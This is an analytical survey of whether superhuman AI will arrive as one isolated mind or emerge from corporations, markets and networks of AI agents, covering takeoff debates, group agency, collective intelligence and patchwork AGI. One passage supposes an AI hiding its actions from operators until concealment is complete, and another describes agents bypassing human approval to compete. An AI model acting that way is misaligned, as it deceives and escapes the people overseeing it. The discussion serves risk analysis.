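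Christiano's argument counts against a long lead, and also against confinement, since AI can't double world output from inside a sealed box. But it is weaker evidence against a lead than it first appears. If progress in Davidson's model were steady, a project one year ahead of its rival could do about an additional quarter of all human work, a large advantage. The argument also allows for a single human-like mind at the end of the process, provided weaker ones came first.

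### A world that has already changed

In an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that these arguments assume a "brain in a box" arriving in a world otherwise like today's. As in the basement story, "box" here doesn't mean confinement.

The assumption that the world is otherwise unchanged matters because such a world has few defences. It has no other AI systems to detect a new one breaking into computers, no laws written after earlier accidents, and no engineers who have dealt with a milder form of the same fault. If the world has already changed, a single mind would have to be much further ahead to cause the same harm. The most advanced AI might not even be a single mind, if general ability comes from many separate services, as Drexler has proposed.

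Garfinkel's objection shows that some well-known arguments assume a sudden, single arrival without justifying it, but it does not rule out a single mind. Taken literally, the assumption is already out of date, because the public and most large companies now use AI. Byrnes avoids this problem because language models are already everywhere in his scenario, but he has to assume that the defences they provide would not be good enough.

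### Kelly's five assumptions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further and denied that superhuman AI was a sensible idea. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, listed five assumptions behind the belief that it would arrive soon, and said there was no evidence for any of them:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
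3. People can make human intelligence in silicon.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems.

Kelly mainly attacked the claim that AI will be human-like. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means little. He noted that nobody calls a squirrel superhuman for remembering where it buried several thousand acorns. He expected a great variety of alien minds, some combined into larger societies of mind.

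His rejection of exponential progress now looks wrong. In 2017 he found that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, and wrote that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. Two years later GPT-2 still struggled to keep a page of prose coherent, but today's models write working software. Intelligence has no agreed unit, as he said, so nobody can say exactly how many doublings this represents, but ten years per doubling is no longer believable.

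Kelly was also too confident that a general machine can't match specialised ones. He argued that every design involves trade-offs. Yet one language model can now translate a contract, explain it and write a program to check its figures, often better than older programs built for one of those jobs. Its abilities are uneven, as Kelly would have expected, but he didn't expect one system to have so many.

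Kelly thought that very human-like thinking would need something like living tissue, because other materials, such as silicon, could not do the same computation fast enough. Chatbots have made this hard to defend if "human-like" describes what a system can do. But he may still be right that their internal processes are quite unlike human thought.

A superintelligence could be finite and still be far beyond any person, so Kelly's complaint about unlimited intelligence was irrelevant even in 2017. He asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, but he had just described calculators and search engines that outperform us in their own fields.

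His objection that has held up best is to "thinkism", his name for the mistake of supposing that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. Experiments on living cells can go no faster than the processes inside the cells. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This makes it less likely that one AI would pull far ahead of its rivals, because even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do has to wait for the results of a drug trial. Waiting for experiments is less of an obstacle in AI research, where most of them run on computers.

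### Apes, humans and hidden thresholds

The evolution of humans from apes, which Yudkowsky relied on in 2008, remains the best reason to doubt that AI will develop gradually. If slightly worse minds were usually almost as useful, some apes should have developed technology only slightly worse than ours, but none came close.

Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so small changes could bring a large gain in that neglected ability. AI developers will try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should make steadier progress in usefulness. Ngo calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thought this influential argument had received too little scrutiny, but after examining it he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

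Yudkowsky replied that evolution still showed that the space of possible designs contains at least one small change with enormous effects, whatever the designer was aiming at. A fairly small number of genes, added to an ape that was good only at ape tasks, produced a creature that could build nuclear power stations, although no ancestor had ever needed one. He granted that current AI training methods reach broad ability by a different and shallower route, but he saw no guarantee that this route would transform the economy before someone found the deeper one.

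Even the jump to human intelligence took a long time to have its full effect. People with modern brains spent most of their history hunting and gathering before any of them farmed, which fits Hanson's view that small insights have to accumulate across a community. An AI might accumulate them much faster, especially if its copies can pass on what they learn directly. Still, the human example is better evidence for a sudden gain in potential than for a sudden takeover.

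Yudkowsky's other reply was that a technology can improve smoothly and still cross a threshold where its effects change suddenly. An AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because they would catch it. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so a small, steady improvement in concealment could completely change its behaviour. Similarly, having nineteen of the twenty insights behind a product doesn't bring 95% of the results. Yudkowsky asked where one could find an earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

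Rules and habits can create thresholds too. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. Useful AI might therefore have little effect on the economy until something powerful enough to get around these obstacles arrives. Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. That would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even if the technology had improved smoothly throughout.

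The example of concealment is convincing about when an AI would act, but it doesn't explain how one project's AI gets ahead of everyone else's. The point about regulation implies something neither man stressed, which is that weaker AI could transform AI research years before it transforms hospitals or roads, because a laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its own AI for research. Christiano's test would then be a poor guide to whether one project was getting ahead, because a lead could grow inside a laboratory without showing up in world output.

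In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes challenges gradualists, who expect smooth progress, by arguing that progress can be smooth only if something slow to fix is holding it back. A gradualist can say of any one easy improvement that engineers will soon exhaust it and hit another bottleneck, but can't say this of every improvement. Computer hardware is the obvious candidate for the slow bottleneck, because chip factories take years to build. Byrnes rejects it only because he thinks the right algorithm would need very few chips.

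## Firms and states as the superhuman intelligence that already exists

Hanson compared an AI project to a company to show how hard it would be for one project to get far ahead of the others. Other writers treat the company itself as an artificial intelligence. If they are right, the first superhuman intelligence was a company rather than one mind in a box, and people have lived with this kind of intelligence for centuries.

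### Corporations as old, slow AI

The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) argued in *Emergences* that corporations and nation states already have the power and independent goals that many people fear AI will develop. These organizations are far more powerful than individuals in some respects and far weaker in others. He calls their goals emergent because they arise from the way the parts interact and may not match what the founders, shareholders, employees or customers want. For example, he thinks Facebook's business model helped conspiracy theorists form groups, though nobody at the company decided to do that. Hillis doesn't rule out human-like machines, but he doesn't expect them to come first, and he thinks the story of the golem, a clay man brought to life, distracts people from the corporations and states that already exist.

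In his view, computers have made these organisations stronger. Large companies used to fill skyscrapers with people whose only job was to coordinate the company's work by telephoning colleagues. Information technology makes this coordination much easier, and it also enforces the rules. An employee could once ignore a policy that seemed senseless or unkind, but software may now prevent that.

Hillis explains why nobody is in control by citing Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he states as the rule that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. A company has vastly more states than its chief executive, so Hillis concludes that no individual can control it. This seems too strong, because a controller needs that much variety only to determine everything a company does, and most owners and governments care about only a few outcomes. A court, for example, can dissolve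 a company without understanding its payroll system.

In the discussion after the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people had become healthier and had fewer accidents as states and corporations grew. She therefore saw no principle that makes corporate goals conflict with human ones. Hillis answered that whether they conflict depends on the balance of power, which technology may be shifting towards very large companies.

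The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017), called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year British law began to let anyone register a company for a fee. Each company has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling insurance. According to Stross, they also share an implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. He compared this to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that ends up turning the solar system's metal into them.

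Stross saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming soon, or that anyone wanted it, since it might choose to be idle. He expected self-optimising tools that resemble a human mind about as much as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. But his figures make companies look less formidable. A typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 today. Stross attributes this mostly to companies taking one another over, which fits his picture of competing AIs, but it also means that most of them are bad at surviving.

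The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond prediction, has already happened. He identified it with the Industrial Revolution and thought it was over by the end of 1918. By then the world had markets and bureaucracies, vast, inhuman systems for processing information that tend to draw more and more of the world into themselves. But Shalizi avoided saying that these systems have purposes, and wrote that they "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". He therefore supports the claim that something inhuman and powerful already exists, but not that it is a superintelligence.

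David Runciman (2023), a professor of politics at Cambridge, calls the same transformation the "First Singularity" in *The Handover*. He thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome, because people can replicate them. A modern blueprint for a state or company can work almost regardless of who staffs it and where. He notes that Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous but share few other attributes. He defines these bodies by their ability to act and is more cautious about whether they have minds. He expects the future to depend on how they interact with AI, and on whether states or corporations control it.

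The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) went further than Shalizi and Runciman by describing corporations as intelligent agents. He thought robots were very unlikely to take over the world and that people should work out how to make corporations behave responsibly. Hillis similarly suggested designing laws of robotics for corporations before worrying about hypothetical machines.

Much of this evidence concerns power, which is different from intelligence. Ten thousand soldiers can defeat any one person without being more intelligent. Showing that a firm is an intelligence in its own right requires evidence that it can form its own views, and that those views can be better than its members'.

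### How a group can hold a view that most of its members reject

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents with beliefs and aims of their own. Much of their case relies on a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The law makes the defendant liable only if the contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it.

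| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority votes contradict one another. Two of the three judges accept each premise, and two reject the conclusion that follows from the premises. If the court votes on the premises and then applies the law, it will find the defendant liable although most of the judges disagree. If there were three premises and each judge rejected a different one, the court could reach a verdict that every judge rejects.

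List and Pettit had proved in 2002 that this is a general problem. Suppose a voting rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. No such rule can guarantee that the group's answers are complete and consistent. So a company that wants a coherent policy must sometimes adopt a position that its members' votes on that issue would not support. List and Pettit think this is why we can't reduce the group's beliefs to its members' beliefs in any simple way.

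The way a group votes can also make it more accurate. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right about each premise, and their errors are independent. If the defendant is liable, a single judge reaches the right verdict 64% of the time, because the judge must be right about both premises. Three judges reach it about 70% of the time if they vote on the verdict, and about 80% if they vote on each premise. If the defendant did the act but the contract allowed it, a single judge is right 84% of the time, three judges voting on the premises 91%, and three voting on the verdict 93%. In both cases the group is more accurate than a single judge, but not by enough to call it superhuman.

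The dilemma shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views, but the group's view may still be foolish. For example, a committee can produce a coherent plan that every member knows will fail.

### Measuring the intelligence of groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general intelligence factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in scores. This factor also helped predict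 how well a group would do on a later task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

This factor depended surprisingly little on the members' own intelligence. Its correlation was about 0.15 with their average score and about 0.19 with the best member's score, so individual scores explained only about 2% to 4% of the differences between groups. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if they took turns more evenly in conversation, and if they included more women. The last effect came largely from women's higher scores on the emotion test.

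Later researchers disputed this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns evenly or from having more women. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data in the same year and found little support for a single general factor.

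The largest analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021) by Christoph Riedl and colleagues, favours Woolley's view. It combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found a robust general factor, which was better predicted by how a group worked together than by its members' individual skill. Woolley and another member of the 2010 team co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent check, but its sample is much larger than the critics had. Some groups are probably generally better than others, though how much of this comes from their members' own ability remains uncertain.

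A more basic limitation of the studies as evidence for superhuman firms is that the factor ranks groups against other groups, so a group could score highly and still do worse than its cleverest member would alone. The factor also comes from small groups working together for a few hours, and a company with 100,000 employees is a very different kind of group.

### Aircraft, rockets and chess

Organisations outperform individuals at some kinds of thinking. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from a website that Yudkowsky co-founded, accepts that Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any single engineer there. But it argues that this advantage depends on how well a task divides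 into parts that people can do at the same time.

Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010. It could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably would not have played much better than that, and it would have lost to the world champion. Thousands of employees can examine thousands of positions, but someone still has to fit their findings into one plan. A company also thinks no faster than the people in it. If a tenth of a project consists of decisions that one person must make in order, adding colleagues can make the project at most ten times faster, however many there are.

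A real test came in 1999, when Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people. The team had a day to choose each move. Four strong young players suggested options, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and about four months, and said he had never put so much work into a single game.

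Kasparov's win shows that tens of thousands of people, with expert advice and plenty of time, do not automatically outthink the best individual. It is much weaker evidence that groups can't do so, because there was only one game, and a team exactly as strong as Kasparov would still have lost to him sometimes. The World also played far better than its average member could have, since an ordinary club player would have lost quickly. And voting on each move is a poor way to form a plan because, as with the three judges, a majority may choose each step without any majority supporting the resulting strategy. Matches between small, practised teams and individuals with known ratings would better test how much a team adds.

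The essayist and psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguished groups from superintelligences more firmly in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015). He argued that no number of chimpanzees could organise themselves into a team clever enough to learn to write, and that no team of ordinary eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster. These examples make it plausible that some problems need a better mind rather than more minds of the same kind. But they leave out what a group can accumulate over time. A long series of communities went from having no writing to developing calculus, which no individual could have done in one lifetime.

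Arbital also proposes a stricter test of superintelligence than doing well at a particular task. People should be unable to spot predictable errors in a superintelligence's estimates or find a better strategy than the one it has chosen. Corporations fail both parts of this test. Outsiders can often see that a company is making a mistake, and its share price then falls. Companies could improve their forecasts by letting employees bet on future events, but hardly any do, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Nobody knows a comparable method for combining people's judgements about strategy, and according to Arbital, companies usually choose worse strategies than their cleverest employee would.

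In his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles says that corporations are "kind of" superintelligent. SpaceX designs better rockets than any engineer could alone, but excelling in one field is not enough to make something superintelligent, since a calculator is also superhuman at arithmetic. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher standard, characterising artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. By that standard, and by Bostrom's, a firm can't be a superintelligence unless it greatly outperforms today's firms.

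Large firms have long been better than any one person at many important tasks, but no firm is better at nearly everything, including strategy. That broader standard is the one that matters for the "AI in a box" picture.

### Why corporations have not destroyed the world

*Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) used the comparison with corporations to question a common argument about AI risk. According to that argument, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, their goals will probably differ from ours, and a very capable system with the wrong goals would probably ruin the future. Grace noted that corporations also pursue goals, care about profit more than human welfare, and can do far more than an individual can. The same reasoning should lead us to expect a catastrophe from corporations, but most people who worry about AI don't expect one. She allowed that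 corporations may be safer because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. If so, the argument about AI must account for these differences by showing that AI will lack whatever makes corporations safe.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace chose the wrong organisations. It points out that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized enormous power and brought disaster on many people. Companies might have been as dangerous if governments had allowed them to keep nuclear weapons. The essay concludes that the overall record of human organisations may not be reassuring, but that it is unclear whether this record supports the argument for AI risk.

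Arbital lists several restraints on corporations. Tobacco companies have acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their employees would still object to being turned into paperclips. Executives may refuse to enrich their company in ways that could send them to prison. Even if a company got away with murdering a rival's chief executive, much of the benefit would go to people who hadn't taken the risk. Companies are also surrounded by other companies, governments and trading partners that think as fast as they do. An AI that could improve its own algorithms, run much faster than people and cooperate perfectly with its copies might escape most of these restraints.

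Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, objected to using the comparison to dismiss AI risk. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had argued that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligent AI was an unconscious picture of unchecked capitalism. Alexander agreed that the two have something in common. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could be in the same position. But he thought it was absurd to conclude that the AI would therefore be harmless, and compared this to deciding that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because stars are the real ones. Some readers replied that Chiang's subject was capitalism and that he had never tried to prove AI safe.

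Grace's argument seems to succeed against the simple version of the case for AI risk, in which goals and superhuman ability are enough to make AI dangerous. It offers little reassurance to anyone who also expects AI to be fast, easy to copy and able to run without human staff, which are the ways a company run by AI would differ from existing companies.

### The fully automated firm

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander noted that people had long discussed replacing workers with robots but had only recently begun to discuss automating corporations themselves. He compared the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer more territory to mine.

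The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more detailed account in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), which imagines a company where every worker and manager is an AI. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to the advantages of being digital, such as the ability to copy AI workers and merge what they learn.

Copying would remove the limit on hiring. A company with one brilliant engineer can't hire a thousand more just like them at any salary, and when that engineer leaves, it loses years of unwritten knowledge. An automated firm could run as many copies of its best engineer as it could afford, each with the same experience, and could also copy a whole team that already worked well together. Runciman thinks corporations spread because people can replicate their structure. Every new company still has to find and train its own staff, but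 Patel's automated firm could copy the staff along with the structure.

Merging would help with communication and management. A human chief executive has limited time and learns about most of the company from summaries that others write, often to make themselves look good. Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with copies throughout the company that review its work in detail and report what they learn to a central "mega-Sundar", which would then know much of what the employees know. This would also address Arbital's complaint that nobody has found a good way to combine people's strategic judgement.

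Patel also expects automated firms to evolve faster than human ones. A successful human company can't pass on its culture reliably, so its next office or subsidiary may be much worse. If an owner can copy a successful firm exactly, change something in the copy and keep whichever version does better, improvements can build up over many generations.

The cost of all this could fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends continue, better hardware and algorithms could make a fixed amount of AI work at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $1 million in five years. But their estimate covers only work AI can already do, and running a whole company may require abilities today's systems lack.

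Copying a trained model is already easy, and copies can share notes, but combining everything that thousands of them have learned into one model without losing anything is a difficult research problem. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In the example of the three judges, the group did better because its members' errors were independent. A vote among three identical judges would be no more reliable than one judge's opinion. An automated firm would also still have to wait for clinical trials and persuade customers to buy things.

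Like any swarm, such a firm could count as one mind or many. Either way, it couldn't stay in a sealed box for long, because it would need to trade.

A fully automated firm would lack a safeguard that human companies have, because it would have no human employees who could refuse to carry out a cruel policy. Hillis worried that software was already making such policies harder for employees to ignore. In an automated firm, any such restraint would have to come from the AI's training, or from the firm's owners and governments.

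## Networks and markets of AI systems as the emerging intelligence

Some researchers expect general ability to arise in a network of AI systems that have different owners, trade with one another and pass work around. A fully automated firm would still have an owner and a plan, but nobody would need to design the whole network, and no system in it would need abilities as broad as a person's.

### Services that improve services

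In 1993, Vinge rejected Eric Drexler's idea of holding superhuman machines behind barriers. Drexler later proposed a different arrangement, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation program, for example, might translate better than any human, and need a great deal of knowledge about the world to do so, but it stops at the end of the document.

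Drexler began with how engineers already build AI. They choose a task, collect data, pick a design, train a system and test it. Each of these steps is also a task, so a service can do it. One service might produce training data, another might search for better designs, and others might test the results for faults. Improving any of these services speeds up the development of the rest. This is the feedback loop of Good's intelligence explosion, except that no system rewrites itself and the gains spread through a research industry.

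Eventually the AI services can develop a new service for almost any task. A historian who wanted to read medieval tax rolls could order a program for it, much as a firm now orders custom software. The collection as a whole then has general ability, although each program in it may be narrow. Drexler thought people would then gain little from building a single general agent, though he accepted that they could, and that the services would make it easier.

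In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had already criticised the similar hope that AI could remain a tool that gives people answers and leaves the decisions to them. He thought agents would outcompete tools because they don't have to wait for human approval. A trading program that needs permission for every trade, for example, will lose money to one that doesn't. He also thought that choosing its own actions makes an AI more intelligent, because a system that decides which data to gather and which calculations to spend more time on will learn more than one that takes whatever its user provides.

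This is only a partial answer to Drexler, because a service can act and plan within its task. The trading program could trade with $10 million until four o'clock and then stop. But competition also affects how people set these limits. If a program that trades for a year without interruption earns more than one that stops every afternoon, its owner has a reason to let it run.

Richard Ngo called Drexler's ideas important in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) but doubted many of his conclusions. Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) uses the job of a chief executive to explain one reason for expecting general systems. Engineers can train a narrow system well when they have many examples and quick feedback, but running a company offers few examples, and a decision's results may take years to appear. An AI chief executive would therefore have to apply general skills learned elsewhere, as human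 chief executives do. Narrow services might then take over the routine work while general agents took the most valuable jobs.

Ngo's view of how AI systems acquire their skills has held up better. Developers now train one large model on a very wide range of material and adapt it to particular jobs, whereas Drexler's model implies many separately trained systems. Drexler may still be right about how people use AI. A general model that does many bounded jobs for many customers behaves much like a collection of separate services, at least until someone gives it an open-ended job.

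### How a patchwork could become general

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three other Google DeepMind researchers cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their patchwork AGI hypothesis. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, and argue that a network may meet this standard before any single agent does.

The hypothesis starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may reason at the level of a doctoral student on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers add to this unevenness when they turn models into agents, because they give them different tools and scaffolding (the program that controls the order in which an agent does things). Scaffolding that follows an accountant's routine should make an agent better at accounts but may make it worse at planning a holiday. So even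 developers who start with similar models end up with agents that specialize in different tasks.

Specialists can then delegate. In the paper's example, someone asks for a financial analysis that is too much for any one agent:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
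3. Agent D, which can run computer code, uses the figures and the market news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The network can do financial analysis even though no single member can. When no agent has the skill for part of a job, the network can divide that part further, restate the problem, or have several agents work on it together.

All of this requires agents to find and understand one another, so the paper gives shared communication standards a large role. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange requests. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later. If it costs almost nothing, the network could grow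 dense faster than anyone can build safeguards. The paper compares this to electricity and information technology, which raised productivity only after firms had spent years reorganising around them.

The paper's economic argument is that the best general model is too expensive for most jobs. Suppose it costs $1 per job, a specialist costs 10 cents, and 90% of jobs are routine enough for the specialist. A program that sends each job to the cheapest adequate system would cut the average cost to 19 cents. The paper adds that specialists may keep a small price advantage even if the best models become much cheaper.

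This is a good reason to expect many kinds of AI system, but a weaker reason to expect general ability to appear first in a network. In the example with the 19-cent average, the general model still does the hardest tenth of the work. If it could also do the other nine-tenths, the general model would be the AGI, and the network would only be a cheaper way to use it. The economic argument would hold equally well before and after a single model reached AGI.

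A network could become general slowly, as agents accumulate skills, or quickly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. By matching each task to an agent that can do it reliably, the new orchestrator might suddenly unlock unused abilities. Tomašev and colleagues also think a network might become general without an orchestrator. Agents could borrow skills from one another directly or buy them in a market, as a builder hires an electrician without anyone directing the whole construction industry. A network with a powerful orchestrator looks more like a single mind, since one system sets the plan and the others carry it out.

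People could also supply missing skills. The authors accept that this could make the idea trivial, because a network that includes humans can already do what humans do. They would still count such a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as giving an expert opinion or moving something in a warehouse.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) is an attempt to quantify the hypothesis with a mathematical model. The agents in the model share a task list, a body of code and limited computing power, so they interfere with one another when they all do the same thing and gain by taking different roles. But crude agents can sustain only a simple division of labour, such as one agent writing code and another reviewing it, and not a whole organisation. If that is right, connecting many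 weak agents won't by itself produce general intelligence. Real agents may not behave as the model predicts, though.

### Recognising a patchwork

Unlike a single model, which a laboratory can test before release, a network with many owners has no release date, so a patchwork AGI might exist for some time before anyone noticed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents exchange the most information and look for stable, closely connected clusters, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores". If the change is gradual, the trend in these measures may be more informative than any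 threshold.

The first of these tests is fair only if the single agent has every tool that the network has. In the financial report example, Agent A can't produce the report alone partly because it has no search engine and can't run code. If its owner gave it both, and a program for reading documents, it might do the whole job. The network would then have passed the test only because somebody had divided the tools among several agents.

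The paper also relies on evidence about single agents that is now out of date. It puts the time horizon of most models on software tasks below three hours, so they fail more than half of the tasks that take a skilled person longer than that. METR, the research organisation that makes these measurements, put OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In May 2026 it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. A longer horizon removes one reason for dividing a long job among several agents, though it doesn't make a model general.

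Google DeepMind researchers hypothesize that AGI may emerge as a patchwork of agents, but they accept that it may instead arrive as one universal model, according to a December 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*. They also acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence. They want people to prepare for a patchwork because agent networks are already becoming more complex.

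This makes the hypothesis that AGI will first arrive as a patchwork fairly easy to disprove. It would be false if a single model could do everything people routinely do before any network of weaker agents could. The result would be harder to judge if a company sold a "single" AI that secretly handed most of its work to other models, because observers would have to look inside the product to tell whether AGI had arrived as one model or as a network.

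### Many agents from one model

Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of a single base model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. This fits badly with the emphasis on complementary skills, because the copies all start with the same knowledge. If Agents B, C and D are one model with three sets of tools, their work could equally be described as a single model searching the web, reading some documents and running some code.

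One can therefore object that a network of copies is really one system running in many places. The objection is strongest when it comes to power, because the company that trained the model can change every copy with one update or withdraw them all on the same day. No company can do that to the independent firms in an ordinary market. A world that ran on a hundred million copies of one laboratory's model would be close to the single-project picture, even if the copies traded heavily with each other.

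The objection is less convincing when applied to collective intelligence. Copies can learn different things by doing different work, as identical twins do when one becomes a plumber and the other a nurse. Models also have a limited context window, the amount of text they can take in at once, and the DeepMind paper notes that a group can get around this limit by dividing the documents among its members. But one copy could read the documents in turn and keep notes, and if that worked as well, the group would only save time.

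The objection also depends on which agents people use. A market in which several companies' models work together would have several trained minds, even if each company supplied millions of copies. It would still have less variety than the number of agents suggests, since a billion agents built on four base models might have only four sets of blind spots.

### "Almost certainly wrong"

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make a much stronger claim than the DeepMind team. They call the vision of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect the next intelligence explosion to be plural and social, with intelligence growing like a city. Eight billion people would interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

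Their main argument is that earlier intelligence explosions came from new social groupings rather than better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy, so in their view the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. Language models continue this history because they are trained on the record of what people have said to one another.

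The paper also cites evidence that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, but this seems to count against its argument. According to the social brain hypothesis, which it cites for this evidence, life in larger groups favoured primates with larger brains, so individual brains still improved, even though social life was the cause. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees raises a similar problem for the argument from language, since chimpanzees also live in groups and never developed anything like language. History supports the weaker claim that clever individuals achieve far more in a society, and this might also be true of a very clever AI.

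They support the historical argument by describing what agents can already do. An agent that faces a hard problem can start new copies of itself, give each a different part and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same, so a temporary organisation grows as needed and disappears afterwards. This is a plausible account of how advanced AI will work, but the organisation comes from one agent, and one project could own all of it.

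Evans and colleagues name no result that would prove them wrong, and it is hard to think of one they would have to accept. They hold that a single reasoning model already contains a society, because it argues with itself in several voices as it works. If a laboratory built one superintelligent mind in a sealed building, they could say that the mind was plural inside, which would make their claim compatible with the picture they reject. For the claim to rule anything out, they would have to predict that a mind cut off from other agents and people will fall behind a network that includes them. One could test this by giving two groups the same model and computing budget, but letting only one use outside agents and human collaborators.

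*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) put the idea more cautiously six months later, saying that AGI "may" arrive through societies of agents, but the same difficulty remains. The essay describes an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools (quoted in Neely, 2026, *Agent networks*). By that definition almost any useful AI is a group. But the essay also makes the testable claim that a good arrangement of weaker models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

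A 2026 paper in the expert insights series from RAND, an American policy research institute, goes further and argues that a distributed superintelligence is already here. The series presents its authors' own perspectives. The paper points to millions of models, agents and applications that are spreading faster than any government can track. They are easy to copy, work quickly, remember a great deal and cost little to run, so the paper argues that even ordinary intelligence becomes powerful when machines supply it. It also argues that when these systems coordinate, the whole ecosystem gains abilities that no single model has. The paper also allows that superintelligence may come from a single model.

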